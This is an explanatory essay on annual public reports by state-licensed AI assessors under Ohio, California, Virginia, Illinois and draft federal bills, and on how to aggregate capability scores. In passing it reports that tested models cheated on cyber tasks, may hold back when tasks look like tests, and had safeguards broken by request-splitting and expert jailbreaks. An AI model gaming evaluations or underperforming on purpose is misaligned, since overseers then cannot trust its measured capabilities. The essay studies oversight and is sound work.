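# Annual Public Reports by AI Auditors: What Combined Findings Can Disclose Without Exposing Trade Secrets

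## What an AI assessor's annual report is

An AI assessor is an outside person or organisation that examines an AI developer or its models and reports a conclusion. In its annual report, the assessor tells a regulator or legislature what it found across all the developers it examined that year. A group of related American bills would require such reports from state-licensed assessors, which the bills call independent verification organizations (IVOs). One of these bills, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, was still before a committee in May 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page. Under the Ohio bill, each IVO would file its report with the legislature, the attorney general and the state auditor. An advisory council in the attorney general's office would then post a redacted version online.

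*H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026), written for the legislature's research service, notes that verification would be voluntary under the Ohio bill. Developers would have an incentive to seek it, because if a verified system later injured someone through a risk that the IVO had checked, the court would start by presuming that the developer was not liable. A private organisation would in effect be granting legal protection on the state's behalf, and its annual report would be one of the few regular opportunities for legislators to see how it does so.

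### Who knows what

Four parties have a stake in the report: the developer, the assessor, the regulator and the public. They start from very unequal knowledge.

The developer knows most. It knows how it trained a model, what its internal tests showed and which incidents it has had, including for models that nobody outside the company has used. (The Ohio bill also covers "deployers", businesses that put a model or an AI application into use or offer it to others, so an assessor's clients could include companies that never trained a model.)

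An assessor knows what the developer shows it and what it finds in its own tests. The amount varies greatly, even between reviews of one developer by the same assessor. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published reviews of two sections of the same document by the AI company Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), solely on the company's internal risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. For the second, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company supplied a private version of the document and extensive other non-public data. Most outside assessments rely instead on public information and publicly available products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal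 for stricter audits of the leading companies. When an assessment does draw on private information, the developer can substantially influence its timing, its scope and what is made public.

Unlike any developer, an assessor with several clients knows how those clients compare. Company A, for example, doesn't know how many problems the assessor found at company B. This comparative knowledge is the main reason to ask for an annual report, since a regulator could otherwise just collect the individual audits.

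Ohio's attorney general would know a lot about the assessor's methods, because an applicant for a licence has to define an acceptable level of mitigation for each risk and give the measurements, baselines, targets and data sources it will use to check that it is met. But most of what the attorney general knew about the developers would be what the assessor chose to pass on.

The public would get the redacted version. That includes customers, journalists and people an AI system has harmed, but also every competing developer and anyone who wants to break into a model or misuse it. An assessor cannot publish for the first group only.

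### The developer's account, the audit report and the annual report

It is easy to confuse the annual report with two other kinds of document, both of which already exist in some number.

Developers write accounts of their own models. A system card describes a model's behaviour and the tests the company ran on it, usually at release. A risk report also argues for a conclusion about how dangerous the company's models are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a long example. One risk it covers is that a model in a high-stakes setting might act on aims its developer never intended. The company's case on this risk rests on eight numbered claims, beginning with "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The report then lists ways the case could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This is fairly candid, but the company picked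 the claims, ran most of the tests and decided what to cut from the public version.

An assessor's report on a single audit judges whether a developer's account is sound or whether the developer complied with a law. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about models automating research and development. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from this source was very low, but did not think the report supported that conclusion. Much of the problem was with an internal survey about how the company used its models. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one when summarising the answers. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own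 evaluations.

A legislator could use a finding like that because it names the company, the claim and the mistake. It also shows why a plain "assessor agrees" can mislead, since the assessor agreed here even though the argument failed.

A bill that the Illinois legislature passed in 2026 sets out what a report on a single audit of one developer must contain. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysis summarises the contents: whether the developer substantially complied with the law, where it materially deviated and why, a detailed assessment of its internal controls, the audit's methods and the information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor's signature. The Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency management agency may see the full report, while the public gets a high-level summary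 from the developer.

An annual report gives up most of that detail in exchange for breadth. The closest published example is probably the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the AI Security Institute, a British government body, released in December 2025 after testing more than 30 advanced models over two years. It consists mainly of aggregated results, which are combined across models or developers so that readers see only totals, averages or ranges. The institute wrote that it meant to illustrate trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". For example, it reported that for certain kinds of malicious request, breaking the safeguards of one model took 40 times as much expert effort as breaking those of another, and that the two were released six months apart. This shows that safeguards differ greatly between models, but the institute's summary doesn't name the two models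 or say whether the same developer made both.

Until then, the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the report was published to improve public understanding and to give government, industry and researchers a shared evidence base. The institute is only partly comparable to an Ohio IVO. It does not pass or fail models, so its report has no counterpart to an IVO's verification decisions. It is also part of the government, so there is no need to check each year whether its funding has made it too friendly to the industry.

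A body other than the assessor could combine the findings. The same Californian analysis describes a draft federal bill under which assessors would send their audits to a government centre, which would publish periodic summaries of the combined findings.

### The eight items in the Ohio bill

Ohio's bill would require eight things in each annual report. In plain words, and with the question that each one could answer for a legislator, they are:

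1. What the examined models and applications can do, in aggregated form, with the benefits and risks to society that the assessor has observed or thinks possible. *What has become possible that the state should prepare for?*
2. Whether existing evaluation resources and mitigation measures are adequate to those risks. *If a model were dangerous, would anyone find out, and would the protections hold?*
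3. The results of the assessor's verification work, in aggregated form. *How often does a system that asks for approval get it?*
4. The remedial measures the assessor prescribed, and whether the developer or deployer complied. A remedial measure is a change that the assessor tells a developer to make after finding a problem. *Do the problems get fixed?*
5. Anonymized descriptions of additional risks, beyond those the assessor has a licence to check, and whether existing protections against them are adequate. *Is there something going wrong that the law did not think to ask about?*
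6. A list of every model and application the assessor verified. *Which products could claim the legal protection?*
7. The assessor's methods, technologies and procedures. *What did the assessor actually do before it approved anything?*
8. Changes in the assessor's governance or funding, or any other change that would put its independence in doubt. *Who pays for these judgments now?*

The wording differs from item to item. Capabilities and verification results are to be "aggregated". The additional risks are to be "anonymized", which means without names and other direct identifiers, though an informed reader may still be able to tell whom a description is about. The sixth item is a list of products, by name. In Ohio, neither word applies to the fourth item, on remedial measures. The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) has nearly the same list otherwise, but would require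 information on compliance with remedial measures to be both aggregated and anonymized.

Part of the list is about the assessor. The attorney general must revoke an IVO's licence if a material change compromises its independence or if technology has made its methods obsolete, and the last two items supply evidence on both points. The second item sits awkwardly with this. An assessor that reports, frankly, that nobody's tests can keep up with current models is also supplying an argument against its own licence. (The attorney general may allow time to put matters right, but only where the public interest requires it.)

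### Why detail is the difficulty

Suppose an assessor finds that a model's safeguards fail when a user spreads a forbidden request over several innocent-looking messages. The assessor could safely publish "Some models had weak safeguards", but that would be nearly useless to a legislator. If the report named the model and described the failure, the legislator could ask the company what it has done about the problem. But the description would also show attackers a method, and if it explained how the safeguard works, competitors could learn something the company had paid to discover.

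The Ohio bill leaves this choice largely to the assessor. The assessor may redact whatever it determines in good faith would risk revealing trade secrets (roughly, valuable information that a company takes care to keep secret), competitively sensitive information or personal information. It may also redact anything whose publication would endanger the security of a model or application. The AI Security Institute similarly withheld the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse.

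In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much can be lost this way. The study examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended significantly on them, so readers at least know that evidence is missing and roughly where.

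About two weeks earlier, Anthropic had held similar powers over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, including a veto on publication, but had redacted nothing. Access probably explains much of the difference. The October reviewers had seen one document, while the November team had seen a great deal of internal data and so could have revealed far more. If so, the trade-off gets worse as assessments improve through greater access.

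Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the unredacted version of METR's study. White (2026) declined on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that the missing material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same heading, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that a good case for not publishing something does not rule out showing it in confidence to a committee whose job is scrutiny.

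Byrne has a point. White's stated worry was about rival developers, who would see a confidential copy only if it leaked. White's letter did not discuss that possibility or give a separate reason for keeping the material from the committee. Whether the public may see a piece of evidence and whether officials may see it are separate decisions, and the exchange went wrong partly because the answer to the first was also used for the second.

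METR was also writing about one named company, so combining figures would not have helped. An assessor with several clients can publish totals without naming the companies. Whether the totals protect those clients depends on how many there are and how the figures are distributed among them.

### An invented example

The table below shows a year's results for a hypothetical assessor that examined 12 models from five hypothetical developers, A to E. "Verified" means the model met its requirements. "Verified with conditions" means the assessor approved the model provided the developer does something further. (Ohio's bill does not set out the possible results, but its section on liability mentions "a condition upon which the verification was expressly based".) "Refused" means the assessor examined the model and would not approve it, and "withdrawn" means the developer pulled out before the assessor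 reached a conclusion. The assessor has the whole table, while each developer knows only its own row.

**Invented figures: one assessor's work in one year**

| Developer | Models examined | Verified | Verified with conditions | Refused | Withdrawn | Remedial measures prescribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 18 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
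| D | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 40 |

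## What current laws and bills require

IVOs will file annual reports under California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Those reports will not have to include any of the figures in the table above. Earlier versions of the bill would have required most of what is on Ohio's list. The other proposals differ over whether the assessor, the developer or a government office should write the account that the public reads.

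**Reporting duties in the main laws and bills**

| Law or bill | What the report covers | Who writes it, and for whom | What the public sees | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, 2025 and January 2026 versions | Six items, including capabilities, adequacy of evaluation, results and remedial measures | Each assessor, for the legislature and either the attorney general (2025) or a new commission (2026) | No order to publish the report | Replaced in June 2026 |
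| California SB 813, as signed | Methods, changes in governance or funding, changes to application information | Each IVO, for the Government Operations Agency and the legislature | No order to publish the report | Signed in September 2026 |
| Ohio H.B. 628 | Eight items | Each IVO, for the legislature, the attorney general and the state auditor | A redacted version online | In committee in May 2026 |
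| Virginia SB 384, as introduced | Eight items | Each IVO, for the state's information technology agency | A redacted version online | Became a study |
| Illinois SB 315 | One developer's compliance with the law | An outside auditor; the developer and two state offices may see it | The developer's own summary | Passed the legislature in May 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Combined findings from all licensed assessors | A government centre, from the audits it receives | The centre's periodic reports | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

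### How California's report shrank

SB 813 was rewritten as an AI bill in March 2025. In the 2025 version, the attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", which later versions call IVOs, to certify AI models and applications. Anyone sued over an injury or property damage that a certified system caused would have a defence, unless the misconduct was intentional.

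CalMatters's Digital Democracy site reproduces every version of the bill, including the full original reporting clause. Under that clause, each organisation would report every year on six matters that closely match the first six items on Ohio's list. Instead of listing verified products, it would report its certifications of developers and of security vendors (outside firms that test a system's safety and security). It would not have to anonymize its descriptions of additional risks.

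The clause did not include Ohio's last two items, on the assessor's methods and independence. The 2025 Californian text covered governance separately, under a provision that each organisation would audit its own board, resources, funding and civil society representation every year and send the findings to the attorney general.

An applicant would also have had to explain how it would collect data for public reporting, protect trade secrets and limit antitrust risk. The antitrust risk arises because competing companies can learn about one another through a body that gathers their figures.

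According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that April, the bill did not specify how the attorney general should monitor the organisations, apart from receiving the self-audit and the annual report. Without those two documents, the state would have delegated a power with no specified way to check how it was used.

In January 2026 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, moved the job of designating assessors from the attorney general to a new AI standards and safety commission. The bill kept the six items and extended them to cover businesses that deploy AI. The commission would also write its own report every two years, summarizing and analyzing the IVOs' standards, gaps and emerging risks, and assessing the state's AI risks as a whole. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7.

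By 16 June, the bill no longer included either report. The commission would now write two tiers of standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and one for systems that go well beyond it. An IVO would be an auditor with the expertise to assess systems against the higher tier. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes the new version at length but does not explain why the annual report was removed.

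Part of the explanation is probably that the new text no longer gave IVOs the duty to certify systems and prescribe corrections, which left nothing to report under the items on certifications, results and remedial measures. That doesn't account for the items on capabilities and the adequacy of evaluation, because an auditor who assesses models against a standard still learns what the models can do and whether the available tests are good enough.

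A shorter reporting duty came back in later amendments, which also abandoned the commission and gave its work to the Government Operations Agency, an existing part of the state government. Under the signed law, an IVO must report:

- summaries of its standards and methodologies;
- any changes to its governance policies or funding that bear on its independence;
- any changes to the information in its application.

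California's list includes the two items on Ohio's list that concern the assessor but omits the six that concern AI systems. The hypothetical assessor in the table could therefore describe its tests and mention a new funder without disclosing its two refusals or 40 remedial measures.

The methods summary still has some value. An IVO must name in its application the benchmarks and metrics it proposes to use, so it will have to report any change to its tests. If several IVOs dropped the same benchmark in one year, a legislator could ask whether it had become too easy for current models, though the law doesn't require the IVOs to give a reason.

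The law also does not require any developer to use an IVO, and an IVO could complete all three items in a year when it examined no models. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria, and the first report comes no sooner than 12 months after designation. An IVO designated on that date would therefore report in 2029 at the earliest.

The agency must put its criteria online, but the chapter doesn't require the same for the IVOs' reports, so members of the public may have to ask for them. The chapter does set out how an IVO must explain redactions in "any published version", so the drafters evidently expected that someone might publish a report.

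The changes are easy to miss. In September 2026, the summary on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy still listed a requirement that IVOs report on the adequacy of evaluation resources, but the signed text directly below has no such requirement.

### What supporters and opponents argued about

In 2025, most of the argument over SB 813 was about liability. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts can already consider whether a company followed good standards, and that injured people shouldn't lose their rights when the standards are bad. A coalition of consumer and children's groups gave the example of a certified AI drone that unintentionally brings down an airliner, and said the developer would escape liability because it hadn't intended the crash. The Senate Judiciary Committee raised similar concerns and added that certifiers competing for business would have a reason to lower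 their standards.

After that hearing the author weakened the protection to a presumption of reasonable care, which a claimant could overcome with evidence. By January 2026 the presumption had also been removed, which took away a developer's main reason to hire an IVO. TechNet, a technology trade association, now objected that the scheme "lacks clear incentives and sufficient guardrails", according to that month's Senate floor analysis.

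TechNet was right about the incentives, which also affect the annual report. Combined figures only describe developers who take part. If a voluntary scheme offers developers little, few will join, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to stay out. Ohio's bill keeps a strong legal presumption for verified systems. Under California's signed law, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but does not settle it.

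The California Chamber of Commerce had more practical objections. In 2025 it argued that the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to choose assessors and that terms such as "heightened care" had no objective meaning. In 2026 it argued that no seven commissioners could know enough to set standards for healthcare, finance, transport and every other use of AI. It also asked whether the standards would have to go through the state's ordinary rule-making process, with public comment and court review. The final law partly addresses the 2026 objections. It has no commission, and the agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

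Fathom, which sponsored the bill, argued that IVOs could adjust their oversight as the technology changed, which fixed rules could not. It compared IVOs to the private board that sets American accounting standards. The Alliance for Secure AI similarly argued that technical requirements written into a statute may be obsolete before anyone applies them. Both arguments are reasonable, but Fathom had an interest in the outcome. In 2025 it told the Senate Judiciary Committee that only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify as assessors and that it was one of them.

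These legislative analyses quote no objections to the annual report itself. The closest is TechNet's 2025 remark that an overly academic approach risked "emphasizing outward-facing disclosures" at the expense of a company's internal testing. So the report's contents may have been lost in a redesign that people wanted for other reasons.

The Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups opposed a companion bill, AB 1405, arguing that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent" and lacked both standards and the resources for complex audits. That argument was a good reason to keep the reporting items, because the item on evaluation resources would have had assessors tell the legislature whether this was true and whether it was still true a year later.

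AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would set up a public registry of AI auditors. Under the 2025 version, auditors would enrol with the Government Operations Agency before performing audits that state law or regulations require, and companies could search the registry to find an auditor. In July 2026 the bill was on the Senate Appropriations Committee's suspense file, where bills with significant costs wait for a decision. At that time, SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also passed, but the signed version has no such condition. The registry would record who performs audits, but a regulator would need another document to learn what the auditors found.

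### Virginia's study and the other states

The bill that Senator Angelia Williams Graves introduced in Virginia in January 2026 differed from Ohio's in who would receive the report. An IVO would report to the Virginia Information Technologies Agency, which would also license it. Legislators would get the same redacted version as the public.

On 4 February the Senate's finance committee proposed a substitute that replaced the whole licensing scheme with a study. The Senate passed it 40 to 0 and the House 84 to 14. When the governor signed it in April, Fathom (2026) called it "landmark AI governance legislation", which overstates a bill that only directs a commission to study the matter. The Virginia General Assembly's *JCOTS* (2026), a committee-approved budget amendment, provided a modest $25,000 for the work.

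The body doing the study is the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, and its report was due on 1 November 2026. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) sets out what it must consider:

- how large the risks from AI systems in the state are;
- whether anyone can measure those risks;
- what mitigation standards exist, and how people currently judge whether mitigations work;
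- what other states do;
- what an IVO scheme would cost.

If the commission favours a scheme, it must consider whether licensing is feasible and which agency could run it. The act doesn't mention annual reports. The original bill would have required every IVO to answer a question about the adequacy of evaluation every year. The act instead requires the commission to answer much of that question once, for $25,000.

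Ohio's bill is therefore the most comprehensive reporting proposal that may still be pending. It would also let the attorney general decide the form of the reports and the period they cover, and would require each IVO to formally verify its report. TechNet's July letter on SB 813 mentions another variant, a pilot programme in Connecticut's SB 5.

### Reports on one developer at a time

Illinois's SB 315 would instead require every developer of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor each year. A developer that expected a bad result could not opt out. Governor J. B. Pritzker had signalled by July that he would sign the bill, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

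An Illinois official could compare the audits and see which developer had departed from the law and how, while the public would have only the developers' summaries. But nobody would have the job of combining the audits. If five auditors examined five developers, and each auditor defined a material deviation differently, the official would have to work out whether differences in the findings came from the developers or the auditors.

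A framework Anthropic released in June 2026 proposes that an independent evaluator publish its own review of a developer's risk report, including whether the cuts to the public version were appropriate. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but would otherwise be largely free to say what it liked, including about how the developer had behaved during the review. This is clearly better for readers than a developer's summary, but METR's November study of Anthropic shows how much the exception for confidential material can cover.

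California's legislators have proposed audits of individual developers many times. An earlier version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required an annual audit of each large developer's compliance with its own safety protocol, with the results going to the attorney general. Bills on companion chatbots and automated decisions had similar clauses, and several called for a public summary. As of July 2026, California had enacted no bill that still contained an AI audit requirement. The committee blamed the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards. SB 813 now begins to supply those rules.

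### Summaries written by government

A government office can also combine auditors' findings. The most direct federal proposal for this is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to the Assembly committee, large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted materials. The IVO would check compliance with the act and judge whether the developer's safety framework and risk monitoring were adequate. A Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the IVOs, review and summarise their audits, and refer problems for enforcement.

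California's SB 53, as enacted, requires a narrower summary. Starting in 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must report each year, in anonymized and aggregated form, on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. These include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury.

Counting incidents is a poor substitute for combining audit findings. In the invented example, two models failed their assessments and the developer of a third withdrew. If none of the three caused harm, an incident summary might omit them all. A year with no incidents could mean that models were safe, or that developers missed incidents or didn't report them. Audits cover models whether or not something has gone wrong, so a summary of audits can include near misses and weak safeguards that have yet to fail.

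Whether the assessor or the government should combine the audit findings is a closer question. The best argument for the government is comparability. Ohio's bill lets each IVO propose its own definition of acceptable mitigation. Our hypothetical assessor approved nine of its 12 models, counting the three with conditions. If a second assessor approved half of its models, a legislator couldn't tell whether it had worse clients or higher standards. A central office could require everyone to use the same categories. It could also pool the clients of all the assessors, where a single assessor can describe only its own. (Ohio's attorney general could get some of the way by prescribing a common form.)

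On the other hand, the office has seen only the assessor's report, not the evidence behind it, and some findings lose important details when they are summarised a second time. For example, METR judged in May that Anthropic's conclusion was right but that its report failed to support it. A central summary could easily count that judgement as agreement and omit the criticism.

Assessors may hesitate to criticise their clients, and an office that licenses assessors may also hesitate to publish evidence that their audits are weak, because it chose them. If each published its own account, readers could at least notice where the two conflicted.

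The January 2026 version of SB 813 would have provided yearly reports from the assessors and a report every two years in which the commission analysed the IVOs' standards and looked for gaps. It was probably the best design here for a legislature, but developers could ignore it. Combined with the compulsory audits in the Illinois bill or the federal draft, it would have covered every large developer and let legislators check the government's account against the assessors'.

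### State reports under a federal law

Congress could preempt, or override, all of the state schemes. A valid federal law prevails over state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also reserve a whole subject for itself. An executive order can't preempt state law alone, but in December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

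The industry's case for a single set of rules is that developers sell the same model everywhere. TechNet argued in July that Ohio, Connecticut and California were each developing their own idea of best practice, and that a developer might face technically incompatible requirements. This is a stronger argument against different safety standards than against different annual reports. Under the state bills, the assessor does most of the reporting and could send much of the same material to several states. The burden on the developer would come from having to satisfy several definitions of acceptable risk.

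A federal law could leave state officials with no access to the audits. Under the Great American AI Act, as the committee summarises it, the federal centre would receive the results and refer matters to the US attorney general and other federal agencies. The summary lists no role for the states. If such a law also displaced the states' own reporting rules, Ohio's legislators would have only the centre's published totals. No assessor would be obliged to answer to them, and their attorney general would have no fuller version on file.

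## Reporting what AI models can do and what risks follow

Ohio's bill calls for "aggregated information" from each assessor on what the examined models can do, but it doesn't specify how to aggregate it. The method can determine whether readers learn about a dangerous model. Suppose our hypothetical assessor tests its clients' models on hazardous biology, scores them from 0 to 100, and treats any score above 60 as dangerous. The five developers' best scores are 22, 25, 31, 34 and 78, for a mean of 38. A legislator who saw only the mean would probably conclude that no model was near the threshold, even though one scored 18 points above it.

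### How separate scores become one finding

An assessor must choose an area to test before it can combine any findings. Cyber attacks, biology and autonomy (a model's ability to carry out long tasks without human help) need separate results, because a model can be strong in one and weak in another. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that models with similar overall accuracy can score quite differently on individual subjects and skills. An overall capability score is therefore a poor guide to any specific danger.

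The assessor must then settle on a test and decide how hard to work at drawing out each model's best performance. When staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks improving the software that let one model use tools and work in steps, its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. If the assessor did this for only one client, that client's model would look more dangerous than its rivals simply because of the extra work.

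How much effort an assessor should put into a test depends on the test's purpose. In the 2026 study *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI allowed each model 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text) per task so that it could compare models over time. AISI accepts that this limit understates what the models can do. It allows up to 100 million tokens in its larger simulated attacks, and expects that more would still help. An annual report could give a fixed-effort score for comparing models and a best-effort score for judging danger. Our assessor should use the best-effort score for the biology threshold, which is about danger.

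To score a model, AISI usually has it attempt each task ten times. Someone also has to check how the model got its answers, because cheating can make a score too high. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models AISI tested for cheating on cyber tasks did so. A score can also be too low, because a model may hold back when a task looks like a test.

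The assessor also has to choose which models to include in the combined result. Our assessor examined 12 models but included only each developer's best. If it had averaged all 12, a developer could have improved the result by submitting several small, weak models.

Finally, each score needs a margin of error. AISI calculates a model's success rate on each task, then divides the standard deviation of those rates (*s*) by the square root of the number of tasks (*n*) to get the standard error, *s*/√*n*. A range of two standard errors on either side of the score should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

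Suppose *s* is 40 points for the model that scored 78. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 4 points and the range is 70 to 86, so the model is clearly past 60. With 16 tasks, the standard error is 10 points and the range is 58 to 98, so the assessor could not be sure the model is past 60. Repeating the same 16 tasks would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few tasks.

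The formula doesn't cover every kind of error. AISI warns that it may underestimate models' maximum capabilities, partly because it often cannot train them further, which a determined attacker might do, so it is safer to read a capability score as a minimum.

### Which figure to publish

The assessor could summarise the five biology scores in several ways.

**Ways to report the scores 22, 25, 31, 34 and 78, with a danger threshold of 60**

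| Published figure | What readers learn | What they don't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Mean: 38 | The general level of the five developers | Whether anyone is past 60 |
| Median: 31 | The level of the middle developer | Anything about the top score, which could be 35 or 100 |
| Range: 22 to 78 | Developers differ greatly, and at least one is past 60 | How many are past 60 |
| Maximum: 78 | How far the most capable model has gone | Whether the others are close behind |
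| Number above 60: one of five | A dangerous ability exists but is not yet common | How far past 60 that developer is |

The mean can also mislead about change. Suppose the leading developer removes hazardous material from its training data and its next model scores 58, while the other four developers improve to 40, 42, 48 and 50. The mean rises from 38 to almost 48, although the number of developers past the threshold has fallen from one to none. (The count alone would mislead too, since everyone is now much closer to 60.)

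Averages are more useful for summarizing benefits, which depend on what most people's tools can do. A single dangerous model may be enough to cause a disaster, so the best short summary of risks is the count together with the maximum. If the maximum would reveal whose model it is, the assessor could publish only the count and give the maximum to the regulator.

The usefulness of a count depends on its threshold, so the report should explain why the assessor chose 60. It also needs a category for doubtful cases. Shanghai AI Lab (2025) placed most models in the middle, "yellow" risk zone for persuasion and manipulation. For biological and chemical risks, it said it could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. Our assessor should similarly report that, on the 16-task test, four developers were below the threshold and one was unresolved.

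### When the tests or the models differ

Scores from different IVOs would be as hard to compare as their approval rates, because each IVO would propose its own tests. Adding developers assessed by a second IVO to the count would also be unreliable, because that IVO's threshold might represent a different level of danger.

Two scores from tests with the same name may not measure quite the same thing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common way to record test results, gives the example of MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning. One group of testers scores it by "COT correct", meaning accuracy when the model writes out its reasoning first. *Evaluation Cards* keeps that label instead of recording the result as "accuracy", so that readers can see the possible difference.

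Results for a single model can be just as hard to combine. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular had OpenAI's model look for flaws in real software. In one case the model ran its own code through a common browser, but Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections. AISI had the same model attack a simulated network. Both found it highly capable, but their results can't be sensibly averaged.

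Developers also update models without renaming them. In spring 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and then received a newer version, which completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that attack before. An annual report that listed one score for "Claude Mythos Preview" could therefore be wrong about one of the versions.

Researchers have a partial solution. If several AI models take the same two tests, their scores show how much harder one test is than the other, and a statistical model can then place all the AI models on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) joined many public tests in this way and found a steady rise in capability over time. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) used ten "anchor" tests to link older and newer tests and estimated the capability of 782 models, though the standard error of the least certain estimate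 was about 100 times that of the most certain.

Ohio's attorney general, who would prescribe the form of the annual reports, could require every IVO to run one small common test alongside its own. That would show whether one IVO's clients generally had more capable models than another's. It would not be enough to convert a threshold of 60 on one IVO's biology test into a score on another's, which would require testing some of the same models on both.

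### The British report as a working case

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* mostly publishes a maximum. It concentrates on leading models released between 2022 and October 2025, and many of its charts have a line that rises whenever a model beats the best result so far. Readers can see how quickly the best results improved without learning who achieved them. The main findings include:

- **Cyber:** the best models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time, up from less than 9% in late 2023.
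- **Autonomy:** models completed more than 40% of software tasks that take a person an hour, up from less than 5%.
- **Biology:** on open-ended questions, the best models scored up to 60% higher than experts with PhDs.
- **Self-replication:** on simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself to other computers, the best success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in about two years.

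The comparisons with people make the numbers easier to understand. They are not danger thresholds, though, because a model that outscores a biologist on a written test might still be little use to an amateur in a laboratory. AISI came closer to measuring danger when it asked non-experts to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable one as those who had only the internet.

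Because AISI withheld the details of its high-risk tests, outside scientists cannot check whether the tests measured danger well. Legislators have to trust the institute on this, and would have to trust a private IVO that withheld the same details.

AISI planned regular editions, but at the start of December 2026 its website still directed readers to the first. During 2026 it published narrower studies that named models. In one, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months. Naming the models makes such findings much more useful, because a bank that runs GLM-5.2 could do little with the same result for "an open model".

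### Capability is not the same as risk

AISI's hardest simulated attack, Zero Energy, is on a network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's record at 12 out of 12 runs. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what an attacker could do after getting round the safeguards or stealing the model, rather than what an ordinary customer can do.

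A report that stopped there would overstate the everyday risk, but one based only on tests of the public product could understate the risk from a skilled attacker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one request in 12 still got through, and an attacker who is refused can try again.

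Our assessor could report three results for the model: its score of 78, the score an ordinary user gets on the same biology questions, and how long an expert needs to break the safeguards. The ordinary user might score only 12, because the model refuses most of the questions. The time needed to break the safeguards is important because, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI broke those of every system it tested, and the broken systems gave forbidden answers almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards. An attacker who succeeded would thus get a score close to 78. The 40-fold difference in effort that AISI reported was between about ten minutes of an expert's time and more than seven hours.

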